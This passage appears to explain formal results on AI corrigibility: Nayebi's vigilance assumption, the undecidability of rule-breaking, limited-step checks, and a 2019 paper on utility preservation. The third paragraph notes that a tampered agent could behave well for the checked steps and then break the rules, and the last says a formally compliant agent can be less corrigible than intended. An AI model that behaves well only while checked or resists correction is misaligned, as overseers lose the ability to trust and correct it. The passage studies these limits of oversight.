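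Nayebi excludes this case by assuming *vigilance*, meaning that the person refuses any action whose expected utility, given what they know, is lower than that of shutting down. If staying off is also harmless on average, the optimal assistant does no harm on average. As with a mentor, the guarantee depends on what the person can recognise. Someone who doesn't know which button is fatal can be vigilant in this sense and still approve the fatal one.

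Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Proofs about particular agents, such as one that can only press left, are still possible. For agents that somebody may have tampered with, Nayebi instead proposes checking a limited number of steps. An agent that behaves well for those steps and presses right on the next one would pass.

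The five conditions may also leave out part of what people mean by corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet all five and a sixth, but it also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than its designer would like.
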